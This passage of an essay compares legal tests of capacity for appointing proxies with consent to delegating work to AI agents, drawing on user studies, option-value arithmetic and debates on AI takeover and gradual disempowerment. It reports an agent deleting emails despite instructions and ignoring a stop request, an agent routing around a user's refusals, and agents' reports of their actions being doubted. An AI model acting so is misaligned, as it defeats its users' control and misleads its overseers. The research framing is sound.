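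That case concerned RD, a man with a learning disability and schizophrenia who had appointed his mother and brothers as his attorneys in 2009. More than a decade later, the court decided that he had lacked the capacity to appoint them and that the power of attorney had never been valid. Nobody accused the attorneys of misconduct. By 2019, a psychiatrist had concluded that RD also lacked the capacity to revoke the power, so he could not have ended the arrangement himself. The court became involved only because the manager of his care home had raised concerns about his finances.

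### When American standards ask for more

US states differ on how much a person must understand to name a health care agent, the American term for a health care proxy. Appel reports that every state that addresses the question suggests a lower standard for naming an agent than for making medical decisions. Some, such as Michigan and California, borrow from contract law and require little more than a sound mind and freedom from pressure. Vermont requires a basic understanding of what it means for someone else to make one's health care decisions, and of who would be suitable.

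In 2013, Jennifer Moye and colleagues proposed a two-part test for hospitals and clinics. Patients must understand what it means to give someone authority over their health care, given that they cannot consent to treatment themselves or may become unable to. They must also be able to choose an appropriate person and express that choice consistently. This is somewhat stricter than what Navin and colleagues proposed, because patients must connect giving someone this authority with their own loss of capacity.

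The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model law for states to adopt, requires less. A person must recognise whom they are appointing and understand the general nature of their relationship with that person. Utah Code's *Capacity* (2025) adopted this wording with effect from January 2026. Utah's earlier law directed assessors to consider whether the person had wanted the same agent over time and whether the choice fitted their past relationships. The new definition is simpler to apply, but it no longer prompts assessors to look for a sudden and unexplained change of agent.

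Appel thinks such a change should matter a great deal. He leaves open which test of capacity to use and proposes varying how closely assessors look and how certain they must be:

| Whom the patient wants to appoint | Scrutiny |
|---|---|
| The person who would decide by default anyway | Least |
| Someone else, with no earlier appointment | More |
| A replacement for an earlier agent, after an event such as a divorce | Usually higher still |
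| A replacement for an earlier agent, for no apparent reason | Most |

He reasons that a careless assessment in the last case is the most likely to go against what the patient really wants, because she has already considered the question and chosen somebody else. But the scale depends little on how much harm an agent could do. If a patient appoints the relative who would have decided by default, she receives the least scrutiny, even when that relative would decide badly.

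The model law requires more when people give up the right to change their minds. Someone with a recurring mental illness may expect to refuse treatment during a crisis that they now want, so they can direct that their instructions may not be revoked during one, using what lawyers call a Ulysses clause. The clause needs two witnesses who are physically present, whereas an ordinary health care power of attorney needs only one, who may take part by video or telephone. The two witnesses must attest that, to the best of their knowledge, the person understood the clause's consequences, including its risks and benefits. States can choose whether to adopt the clause, and patients can choose whether to use it.

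The two rules together suggest that people may need to understand little about an appointment they can easily end, but should understand the risks before making one they can't.

### Three parts of reversibility

"Easily end" needs a more exact meaning, because a principal can end an agent's authority without returning to where she started. A delegation is reversible at a given time, within a stated period and budget, if the principal could do all of the following:

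- **Revoke:** end the agent's authority in law and in practice, so that it can no longer act for her.
- **Resume:** do the work herself, or have someone else do it, about as well as before.
- **Undo:** put the people affected by the agent's actions back in the position they would otherwise have been in.

The date matters because a delegation can become harder to reverse even if its terms never change. The period and budget matter because most things are reversible for someone with unlimited time and money. The figures for the wholesale firm might look like this:

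| | First month | Ninth month |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke | One day, no cost | One day, no cost |
| Resume | One day, because the employee can take over | Three months and 15,000 euros to hire and train someone |
| Undo | Cancel one order | Renewed contracts run for another year, and some customers have left |

If the owner allows herself a week and 1,000 euros to reverse the delegation, she can do it in the first month but not in the ninth. If a test covered only whether she could withdraw the agent's authority, the correct answer would be the same in both months.

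The law on powers of attorney has similar gaps. RD could in principle revoke the power his family held, but by 2019 he could not do so in practice. Revoking a power also doesn't necessarily undo what an attorney has already done. The UK Parliament's *Enduring Powers of Attorney Act 1985* includes a section protecting attorneys and third parties when a power turns out to be invalid or someone has revoked it. Without such protection, few people would risk buying a house from an attorney, but it can also bind a donor to a sale he would never have wanted.

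Some effects can't be undone. If the agent sends a customer's confidential prices to a competitor, the owner can pay compensation but can't make the competitor forget the prices.

### What a way back is worth

In a 1974 paper on the environment, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why an irreversible decision can be a mistake even when its expected benefits exceed its costs. If a government floods a valley for a dam, it can't use what it later learns about the valley's value, but if it waits, it can still build the dam. Keeping the choice open therefore has a value, which economists call the option value, even to someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

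Suppose the owner will know by the end of the first year whether the agent is good at the job. There is a 60% chance that it is, in which case it will earn the firm 30,000 euros more in the second year than the employee would have. There is a 40% chance that it isn't, in which case it will cost the firm 40,000 euros. If she has no way back, her expected gain in the second year is:

0.6 × 30,000 − 0.4 × 40,000 = 2,000 euros

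If she can return to the old arrangement at no cost, she will do so only when the agent is bad, and the loss disappears:

0.6 × 30,000 + 0.4 × 0 = 18,000 euros

Being able to reverse the decision is worth the difference, 16,000 euros. An owner who looked only at the first calculation would see a small profit and might let the employee go without realising what she was giving up.

The value shrinks if going back is expensive or if she doesn't notice that something is wrong:

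| The owner's way back | Expected gain | Value of the way back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 euros | 0 |
| Free, and she always notices a bad agent | 18,000 euros | 16,000 euros |
| Costs 15,000 euros, and she always notices | 12,000 euros | 10,000 euros |
| Free, but she notices only half the time | 10,000 euros | 8,000 euros |
| Costs 40,000 euros, and she always notices | 2,000 euros | 0 |

In the last row, she still has the legal right to withdraw the agent's authority, but that right is worth nothing because using it costs as much as keeping a bad agent.

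The table also helps show how much she should pay to keep the employee available, perhaps for one day a week. If this would make going back free, it is worth up to 16,000 euros when she would otherwise have no way back, but only 6,000 when she could otherwise hire a replacement for 15,000. In practice she won't know these probabilities, so the figures are more useful for seeing what matters than for setting a budget.

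The chance to reconsider has option value only if the owner might learn something new during the year. The calculation also assumes that she will use new information sensibly. People who sign a Ulysses clause expect not to do so during a crisis, and for them the ability to change course may do more harm than good.

The owner can grasp the consequences well without knowing any of this arithmetic, but she needs to see that letting the employee go is a separate decision from trying the agent, and that it would be better to decide about the employee after learning how well the agent works.

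### How far the comparison with an AI agent holds

The argument that people can choose a proxy on trust applies poorly to AI agents. JG has known his mother all his life, and she can guess what he would want in a situation they have never discussed. An AI agent's owner may have a record of how it has performed, but the supplier can replace the underlying model while keeping the product's name, so the agent the owner tested in January may not behave the same way in June. On Appel's scale, replacing a trusted proxy for no apparent reason calls for the most scrutiny, and an update can amount to a replacement that the owner did not ask for.

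An AI agent also differs from a human attorney in that it can be copied. An attorney who misunderstands an instruction usually makes one mistake at a time, and somebody may notice before the next one. If the agent's supplier runs twenty copies, they can all make the same mistake with different vendors on the same afternoon. The effects are then harder to undo, even if the owner can stop every copy at once.

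It is less clear that unforeseen uses set AI agents apart from human attorneys. An attorney with general authority can also do things the donor never considered, which is why Hoffmann wanted donors to understand that the attorney could do almost anything with their property. An owner needs the same warning if her AI agent can take on new kinds of task without asking. The difference is that a relative who has known the donor for years can use that knowledge to fill gaps in the instructions, and can also feel ashamed of exploiting those gaps.

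Legal duties may matter more than any of this. The Uniform Law Commission's model law allows only a human being to serve as a health care agent. It also bars a nursing home's staff from acting for a resident unless they are related to the resident, because residents depend so heavily on the home. A human being isn't always legally required, since one of JG's attorneys is a company. But the company acts through people with professional duties, and a court can demand its records. An AI agent has no such duties of its own, and its supplier may profit when customers give the agent more authority.

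Humphreys could accept a modest standard of understanding because these safeguards would remain after JG signed. A supplier could provide partial substitutes, such as complete records of what the agent did, independent audits and a promise to pay for its errors. The owner's understanding matters more when there are fewer safeguards.

The four matters from *Re K (Enduring Powers of Attorney), In re F* carry over better than the argument from trust does:

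| What a donor must understand | What the owner would need to understand |
|---|---|
| The attorney can take complete authority | Which payments, contracts and messages the agent can handle without asking her |
| The attorney can do almost anything the donor could | Whether the agent can take on new tasks or pass them to other programs |
| The authority continues after the donor loses capacity | The agent will keep acting after nobody at the firm can check its work |
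| The donor then needs a court to revoke the power | By then, taking the work back will be slow and expensive |

The criterion that people should be able to explain their choice of proxy also applies to choosing an agent, although a good explanation would have to refer to the agent's record and supplier rather than affection. Kim discussed with The Hospitalist the idea of a "concurrent proxy", who makes decisions jointly with the patient while the patient still can and learns what matters to them. The owner and the agent could similarly approve each contract together for the first few months. She would learn how it handles hard cases, though she would have to repeat some of this joint work after a major update.

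The comparison is weakest at the point when the principal loses control. In Northern Ireland, an attorney who has reason to believe that the donor is becoming mentally incapable must apply to register the enduring power. The donor's relatives receive notice and can object. No similar step occurs when a firm gradually loses the ability to check its agent, and the owner may not notice the change. A supplier could add one by asking her to confirm the delegation again when the employee who could take back the work has resigned but not yet left.

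## What studies show about people who authorise AI agents

Asking the owner to confirm the delegation again will protect her only if she reads and understands the request. People often do neither when software asks them for permission. A 2012 study by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that Android users paid limited attention to the permissions apps requested and understood them poorly.

An AI agent's requests are harder to judge than an app's because an app asks for a fixed list of permissions, such as access to the camera, while an agent chooses its actions as it works. The user has to judge both what an action would do and whether it is part of the task.

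### How well people say they understand their agents

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied software practitioners who use coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. They interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood their agent's behaviour, 24.3% said they partly did and 0.9% said they did not. But almost half of the interviewees described understanding it only partly or not at all.

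The researchers warn that the survey and interview answers are not directly comparable, since survey respondents picked from fixed options. One interviewee said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me." Someone like that might tick "full understanding" on a survey if they thought the question was about the agent's output. Follow-up questions in an interview soon reveal what a person can't explain, much as open-ended questions did in the consent studies.

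In the same survey, 84 of the 115 respondents claimed full understanding and 72 (62.6%) doubted that agents were taking the actions they reported, so at least 41 people did both. Their answers do not necessarily conflict, because a person who understands an agent well may know that its reports are sometimes wrong. But by full understanding, they can hardly have meant that they always know what an agent is doing.

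In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) had 16 people try two ways of giving an agent permission. In the standard version, they could allow an action once, deny it or choose "Always Allow", which lets the agent use the same tool again for any purpose without asking. In the researchers' own version, a lasting permission covered only a limited area, such as one folder. Participants rated how well they understood what they were authorising, and the median was 4 out of 5 for the standard version and 5 for the new one. Yet only three of the 16 had said beforehand that they read permission prompts carefully.

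### What people know and what they expect

Neither team checked these ratings against a test of knowledge, although a principal could easily get facts about agents wrong. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was text that the agent might not follow, whereas a permission setting in separate software could have blocked the deletions. A principal who doesn't know this difference may wrongly believe that an instruction guarantees the agent will ask first.

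Refusals can also have less effect than people expect. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had turned down several requests from Codex. The agent stopped asking but continued the work another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), a study of how people share data with agents, came closer to testing knowledge. Participants made 20 decisions about permissions, and in five of them the agent asked for data that the task did not need. Someone who agreed to such a request may have missed the mismatch or noticed it and not minded, so a tester would have to ask why they agreed. The researchers also warned participants on every question that the agent might collect unnecessary data, which probably made them more alert than they would be at home.

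Beginners seem to predict an agent's behaviour poorly. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), the participants had never used an agent before, and they learned how agents behave mostly by seeing the results. Some typed only the first step of a task, and the agent treated it as the whole task. Learning from results is reasonable with an agent that makes slides, since a bad slide does little harm, but it is risky with an agent that has lasting permission to send emails.

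Li and colleagues came closest to testing whether people could predict what a permission would allow. After the tasks, they described to participants four cases in which "Always Allow" had let an agent go further than the user intended, for instance by reaching other files or sending information to new people. Across the four cases, most participants said they had not expected this, and their median concern rating was 5 out of 5. The same people had rated their understanding of what they authorised in the standard version at a median of 4. They apparently understood the immediate action better than what the permission would later allow.

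The result needs a better-designed follow-up. The researchers asked about expectations only after participants had just spent most of an hour with a tool designed to prevent such cases. "Expect" is also ambiguous, because a person may know that a permission covers every file on her computer and still not expect the agent to open the one with her passwords. A tester could avoid both problems by showing people the "Always Allow" button first, asking which of ten later actions it would let through, and checking their answers against the software's rules.

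### What people approve when an agent asks

Yan measured what people do. In this experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven went beyond them, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan compared three arrangements:

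- Participants approved or refused every action.
- An AI model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven extra ones, to the participant.
- Participants set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The people who set their own standing rules stopped the fewest extra actions. About 60% of these actions went ahead in their group, compared with 46% when a model did the screening and 40% when participants decided everything. The difference between the standing-rules group and the group that decided everything is fairly well supported, at about 20 percentage points after adjustment, but the smaller difference from the model-screened group could be due to chance. Yan also recruited some people only for the standing-rules group, so the comparison was not fully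 randomised.

Few of the extra actions went ahead because of the rules alone. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an extra action, they approved it two times out of three. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 extra actions that went ahead. They still reported a strong sense of control under all three arrangements, so that feeling was a poor guide to how many extra actions the agent took.

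The 133 approvals should not all be counted as failures of understanding. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any amount of money, and a person who approves 12 dollars for travel insurance knows roughly what she is buying. Yan classed the actions as overreach because they were outside the assigned tasks, but some were arguably helpful. In the standing-rules group, everyone the agent asked about phoning the airport to confirm the flight agreed.

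These participants may have misjudged their own later behaviour. Somebody who picks "ask" over "allow" presumably expects to say no fairly often. The payday borrowers in Indiana made a similar mistake when they overestimated how much a reward would change their borrowing. Yan did not ask participants how many requests they expected to refuse, but the question would be easy to add and would test how well they predicted their own behaviour.

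### Regret about what an agent did

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, for five everyday tasks. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first. The students knew that the email went to a test account.

The 20 participants rated the agent's success at 4.30 or more out of 5 on four of the tasks and at 3.70 on the email task. Yet all 20 named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task, and 18 wanted a preview. They rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at an average of 4.65 out of 5 for the email task and less than 3 for every other task. The researchers call this pattern delegation regret, meaning that users regret that the agent did more than they would have authorised, even if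 it did the job well.

This kind of regret is evidence of how well a person grasped the consequences, because the quality of the email doesn't explain it. A student who likes the wording but wishes she had seen the email before it went out probably didn't imagine it being sent unseen when she gave the instruction. One participant admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it.

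But regret is weak evidence, because people can regret what they foresaw and fail to regret what they didn't.

| | She expected the email to go out unseen | She did not expect it |
|---|---|---|
| She regrets it | She foresaw it but misjudged how much it would bother her, or had no real choice | She failed to foresee something that mattered to her |
| She does not regret it | She foresaw it and accepted it | She failed to foresee it, but saw no harm in it |

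The study can't show how many students belonged in each cell, because the researchers didn't ask them beforehand what they expected the agent to do. The researchers had assigned the task, so a student who foresaw the problem would have gone ahead anyway. They also inferred regret from answers to a question about the most confusing or risky part of the task, which a student with no regrets might still answer with a complaint. The absence of regret is even weaker evidence of understanding, because a person who never learns that an agent has read her bank records will not regret giving it access.

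Surprise is better evidence than regret that people did not foresee a consequence, because people aren't surprised by what they expected. In the scheduling task, eight of the 20 students were surprised that the agent had saved a file on the computer without telling them. The file was harmless, but these eight had not realised that the agent would save one when asked for a schedule.

The students' wish for the agent to ask first was weakest in the task with the highest stakes, which was checking which version of an assignment to submit. They could look at the file themselves before handing it in, but they could not recall the email once it was sent. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that the students wanted to be asked first when they could not undo an action that other people would see. That is plausible, though the two tasks also differed in other ways, and every student did the tasks in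 the same order.

### What people say they want to hand over

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of an everyday task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Each person answered for nine of 45 tasks. They chose "the entire amount" 15.0% of the time and "none" 16.0%, with most answers in between. People were most keen to hand over travel and communication, and least keen to hand over mental health and emotional support.

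Respondents who wanted at least some help also described in their own words how the AI should help. Only 8.8% of these answers explicitly included some review, approval or final say by the person. One respondent wanted the AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes".

This is a small share compared with the 20 students, who all objected to the missing confirmation. Perhaps people seldom think about approval until an agent acts without it, but the wording of the questions could account for much of the gap. The students answered a question about risk, whereas the survey's open question did not mention oversight. The survey also included tasks with little to approve, such as finding a recipe.

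These answers are about preferences. A respondent who wants an AI to manage all her finances would give the same answer whether or not she had thought about how she would take them back after two years.

### Whether people choose to widen an agent's authority

People give agents more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic has published figures on this for its agent Claude Code, which asks for approval before each action by default but lets users turn this off. New users let it run without asking for a whole session about 20% of the time, according to The Decoder. Among users with at least 750 sessions, the share is above 40%, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki.

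In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reproduced by The Greek Courier, Anthropic describes a gradual shift that suggests growing trust. It adds that some users may be adjusting the product to match their preference for greater independence as they get to know it.

These figures compare newer users with more experienced ones, so the share who let the agent run freely could rise without anyone changing their habits. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users let the agent run freely and 80 approve every action. If 50 of those 80 find the prompts tiresome and stop using the product, the share who let it run freely doubles to 40%. Such a lopsided loss of users is unlikely, but a milder one could explain part of the rise.

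In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of the 107 practitioners who answered the questions about permissions said they had become less careful about requests over time. Some had grounds for this, since 31.8% said they paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably, but others described fatigue and deadlines. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In the study by Li and colleagues, 13 of the 16 participants had used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts.

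Whether users chose the wider authority or drifted into it therefore depends on what counts as choosing. Users have to change a setting or click a button to let an agent run freely, but a person who does so to stop the interruptions is choosing fewer interruptions and grants the wider authority as a side effect. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approvals as evidence of what a user wants. Wheeler and colleagues' survey doesn't settle the question either. People who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do slightly more of that task, but they may have tried it because they already liked the idea of using AI for it.

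Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, which counts against pure drift. In Anthropic's figures, the rate rises from 5% to about 9%, according to jc-aiwiki. Some of these users may have stopped approving each step in advance and started watching for trouble instead. That can work well for code, where a programmer can restore an earlier version, but not for an email that has already been sent.

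In the wholesale firm, drift could start before the employee leaves if they get used to the agent's requests and read them less closely. Fewer reported errors would make the spending limit rise more often, and there would be more to check.

Conversations with chatbots offer a larger but less direct body of evidence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users might come to believe false things, adopt value judgements that were not their own or act against their values. Some users, for example, asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and appeared to send it unchanged. Even the most common severe risk, that of forming false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

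Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate set of conversations that users had rated. The researchers don't know why, though different people may have started giving ratings. Users also gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than usual, which could mean that they were content to defer to the AI. But some users who had sent messages written by the AI later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". A good rating at the time is therefore poor evidence that a person would later approve of having deferred to the AI.

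Sharma and colleagues also argue that such effects compound. Someone who acts on a distorted belief may end up in circumstances that reflect the distortion, and then make further decisions from there. This is plausible, but they could analyse only single conversations, so they could not observe it over time.

### No validated test of long-run delegation

There appears to be no validated test of whether people who delegate to an AI agent understand what that will lead to over months or years. Even for narrower purposes, researchers mostly write their own questions. Pochampally and colleagues say they did so because no existing instrument captured people's concerns about authorising individual actions. Salerno and colleagues tried out their survey on three doctoral students. A trial like that can catch confusing wording, but it can't show that people who claim to understand fully actually do.

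*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) notes that it is difficult to help users form an accurate mental model of how an agent works and what it can do. It calls for research on how to tell users what agents are capable of. Methods for studying such mental models were still the subject of a research workshop, *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), in September 2026.

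The existing studies also ask people what they understand or expect only in a single sitting. The studies that cover months rely on records of use instead.

| Study | What it offers evidence of | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| Salerno and colleagues | Self-rated understanding | One interview or survey |
| Li and colleagues | Self-rated understanding, and expectations recalled afterwards | About an hour |
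| Yan | Approvals, and self-rated control | About 11 minutes |
| Pochampally and colleagues | Self-ratings, surprise and regret | About 45 minutes |
| Wheeler and colleagues | Preferences | One survey |
| Anthropic's figures on Claude Code | Automatic approvals and interruptions | Months |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations and ratings, with some regret | About a year |

None of these researchers asked people what they expected their agents to be doing in six months' time and then went back to check.

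## How a test for delegation to AI could be built

An owner's expectations have to be recorded in a form that can be scored before anyone can compare them with what happens later. The test proposed here does this for the owner of the wholesale firm. It has not been validated, and its sample answers are fictional. Its five parts cover the scope of the agent's authority, how the terms apply to her own firm, what would happen if conditions changed, growth over time, and taking the work back.

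A full version would need about four questions in each part. The best time to give the test is at the end of a trial month, when the owner has seen the agent work and the employee, Jonas, is still at the firm. The owner may consult the terms and use a calculator, because she could do both at her desk and she can't copy the answers out of the terms.

### One question from each part

To test whether the owner knows the scope of the agent's authority, an interviewer could ask, "The agent finds a new supplier who charges less than your current one. May it sign a two-year contract with them, and what would stop it?" A good answer would be, "No. It may renew the contracts I already have, but new suppliers aren't on the list, and I've set the software to block any other signature." A poor answer would be, "No. I told it to check with me on anything big." Both owners would give the same answer to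 a yes-or-no question, but the second is relying on an instruction that the agent might not follow.

For the part about her own firm, the interviewer could ask, "Which supplier would it hurt most to lose? What could the agent do in the next three months that would affect your dealings with them, and who would notice?" A good answer would be, "The dairy. Their contract comes up in March, and the agent might renew it at the list price, because they only agreed our discount over the phone. Jonas would spot that, but I wouldn't." A poor answer would be, "It could renew a contract on bad terms and nobody might notice. That's a risk with any of these systems." The poor answer is true, but it is about agents in general. The scorer should also check details like the March date against the firm's records, since a specific answer can still be wrong.

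A what-if question could be: "Suppose you pay Jonas 50 euros for each of the agent's mistakes he reports, and the agent works exactly as well as before. What happens to the spending limit?" A good answer would be: "It rises more slowly, because he'd look harder and report more mistakes, even though the agent wouldn't be any worse." A poor answer would be: "It rises faster, because the agent will learn to be careful." An owner who says this has assumed that the agent improves, though the interviewer said it wouldn't, and has overlooked that only reported errors count.

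The question about growth should use a figure that matters to the firm. If the firm buys 30,000 euros' worth of stock a month, the interviewer could ask, "If nobody reports an error, how long will it be before the agent could spend more than that in a month?" The limit passes 30,000 euros after 20 months. A good answer would be, "It doubles about every five months, so 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000. Towards the end of the second year." A poor answer would be, "It goes up by 300 euros a month, so not for seven or eight years." The scorer could accept anything from 18 to 24 months, because an owner who is slightly wrong would probably make the same plans. With several such answers, she could also estimate the owner's α, as Levy and Tasoff did.

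The part on taking the work back combines a prediction with a trial. The interviewer asks, "Suppose you ended the agent's authority tonight and Jonas had already left. How much of tomorrow's work would you get done, and how long would it take before the firm ran as well as it does now?" A good answer would be, "I'd get the orders out and answer perhaps half the customers. Renewals would have to wait, because only Jonas knows what we pay. I'd need about three months to hire and train someone." A poor answer would be, "I'd be back to normal by Monday. I ran this place for ten years before there were agents." This answer is poor because she had Jonas's help during those ten years.

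Then, on an ordinary working day, the owner switches the agent off and does the work herself. Jonas stays at home, because otherwise the day might only show that he still knows his job. Suppose 20 tasks come in and she expected to finish 18. If she finishes nine, she has good reason to revise her estimate of how long a full return would take.

One day is a small sample. She might keep up by working until midnight, which she couldn't do for three months, and perhaps no important contract will come up for renewal that day. The trial also covers only revoking the agent's authority and resuming its work. To find out whether she knows what she could undo, the interviewer could show her the agent's log for the past week and ask which actions she could no longer cancel.

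### Five results instead of one

Suppose each part has a maximum of 8 points, and two owners get these results:

| Part | Owner A | Owner B |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of authority | 8 | 6 |
| Her own firm | 7 | 6 |
| What-if questions | 7 | 6 |
| Growth over time | 8 | 6 |
| Taking the work back | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 31 | 31 |

Owners A and B both score 31 points out of 40, or 78%. Owner B could use a little more explanation of most topics. Owner A understands the rest of the arrangement very well but is badly mistaken about how she would get out of it. A supplier who saw only the totals would treat them the same.

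*Optimizing the HIV/AIDS informed consent process in India* describes a screening programme in which women had to answer at least six of eight questions adequately before they could sign the consent form. One question was whether they could refuse the HIV test. A woman could answer that question wrong and still pass, although the counsellor had a chance to correct her before she signed.

The parts on scope and on taking the work back should each have their own pass mark. Scope needs one because it concerns what the owner is authorising. Taking the work back needs one because an owner who is wrong about it may not find out until she urgently needs to do it. She should pass that part if her estimate is realistic, even if taking the work back would be slow. For example, she could correctly say that it would take three months and 15,000 euros, and accept this.

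The part of the test on growth needs a pass mark only if the spending limit can keep rising. A supplier who capped the limit at 5,000 euros would protect the person consenting better than a test could. The other two parts work better as a guide to what the supplier should explain again, because there is no obvious point at which someone foresees enough.

With a pass mark, people who understand the material can also fail by accident. Suppose an owner understands everything but slips on one question in 20. If she has to get five essential questions right, she will pass only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Asking her a second, different question on any point she missed would raise this to about 99%, if one slip doesn't make another more likely.

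The test's designers also have to decide what happens to people who fail. *Health care users' acceptance of broad consent for storage of biological materials*, a study of biobank consent in Uganda, reports that researchers lack guidance on this. Researchers usually have to enrol a person or turn them away, but an owner can delegate part of the work. If she fails the part on scope, the agent could draft renewals for her to sign. If she fails the part on taking the work back, she could keep Jonas for one day a week until she passes.

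### Who decides which answers are right

Laura Beskow and colleagues built their answer key for biobank consent with a Delphi process, in which experts answer separately and can revise their views between rounds. *Exploring Understanding of “Understanding”* (Beskow and Weinfurt, 2019) reports that the panel needed three rounds to reach at least 70% agreement on each essential point. The researchers turned these points into quiz questions and refined them in about 60 cognitive interviews, which check whether people read a question as its writers intended.

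They then gave the quiz to a national online sample, with a pass mark of 100%. Anyone who missed a question reread the relevant part of the consent form and answered another question on the same topic. About a third still failed, so the panel shortened its list.

Beskow and Weinfurt later interviewed about half of the panel. More than three-quarters supported a minimum standard of understanding, but about a third of those would still have let people join without meeting it. One panellist said of the change of heart, "We all kinda backed down". Most kept the same position when asked about a riskier cancer drug trial, although all of them thought understanding mattered more there. So the low risk of a biobank only partly explains their reluctance to turn people away.

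Beskow and Weinfurt advise researchers to find out how many people would meet various standards before choosing one. A panel that did this would not be surprised by how many people fail, but it might leave out whatever people find hard. For the owner's test, the panel should therefore list the essential points first, then look at the failure rates and publish its reasons for any change to the list. If many owners misjudge how the limit grows, the supplier should simplify the formula before anyone drops the question.

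A panel for the wholesale firm could include accountants, commercial lawyers, engineers and owners who have used AI agents. The supplier's staff should hold less than 30% of the seats, because the supplier may earn more when customers delegate more, and under a 70% rule a larger group could keep any point off the list.

### When experts disagree about the facts

Beskow's panel disagreed about what people need to know, but could rely on the consent form for the facts. Experts on AI disagree about the facts themselves, especially about what will happen in the next few years.

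Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on people's ratings, is among the most worried. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) explains that he meant AI systems pursuing goals of their own with nobody able to stop them. He put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen.

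In the same month, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than the speed of AI progress will. Like Christiano, they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. But the two views suggest very different answers if a tester asks the owner how much of her trade AI agents will be running in three years, or whether anyone will be able to stop them.

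A panel's majority vote on such questions would be a poor answer key. An owner who disagreed with the majority might turn out to be right, and her score would mostly reflect whose forecasts she trusts.

The test can instead give the owner credit for knowing what is uncertain. The interviewer reads out statements, and the owner says whether the terms settle each one, whether she could check it in the firm's own records, or whether experts disagree about it.

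| Statement | Best answer |
|---|---|
| After 12 months without a reported error, the limit will be above 10,000 euros | The terms settle it |
| The agent may pass a renewal to another program | The terms settle it |
| The agent makes fewer bad renewals than Jonas did | She could find out |
| The last update changed which suppliers the agent prefers | She could find out |
| In three years, agents will run most wholesale firms without supervision | Experts disagree |
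| In three years, nobody will be able to stop some AI systems | Experts disagree |

An owner who answers "experts disagree" to every question gets two out of six, no more than she could expect from guessing. This matters because people can use that answer to avoid thinking about the question.

For each disputed statement, the interviewer should also ask the owner what she would do if it came true and if it did not. She might say: "If agents get much better, I'll be tempted to hand over more, so I want a ceiling in the contract now. If they don't, I'll need somebody who knows the suppliers. Either way I'm keeping Jonas for another year." A panel can judge whether this plan makes sense without agreeing on a forecast. A Brier score would be little use here because the outcome would come years after she signed.

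The panel should also review the answer key at least every six months, because experts may come to agree on a disputed point and an update to the agent can change which answers about its behaviour are correct.

### A combined effect that nobody chose

Even an owner who got full marks on the test would have consented only to what happens in her own firm. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that many decisions to delegate to AI could together cause people to permanently lose influence over their societies, even if no AI tries to seize power.

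Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well at present, partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, but more because these systems need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of the work, that need shrinks, and so does the pressure to give people what they want. Trouble in one system can then spread to the others. For example, a company that has grown rich by replacing its workers can use the money to lobby against rules that would protect workers.

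Competition would keep the process going, because firms that insist on close human oversight could lose business to firms that don't. All this could happen even if every AI system did what its user asked.

This is awkward for consent because each owner could understand her own decision perfectly. Suppose 10,000 wholesalers can each gain 15,000 euros a year by handing their buying to agents, but each firm that does so costs every wholesaler 3 euros a year, because fewer people learn the trade and those who know it cost more to hire. If all of them delegate, each gains 15,000 euros a year and loses 30,000. An owner who foresees all this could still reasonably sign, because holding back on her own would mean giving up 15,000 euros to save herself 3.

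No one else could consent to the combined result either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes loss of control at the scale of humanity as a build-up of local, often rational delegations, and points out that humanity has no defined seat of authority.

In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson replies that people would still own the companies and machines, so they would receive the income from AI. He finds the argument convincing only when it assumes AI systems that don't serve human interests or ends with a few people holding most of the power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than either of those outcomes. He adds that people are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to AI that serves them might be an improvement.

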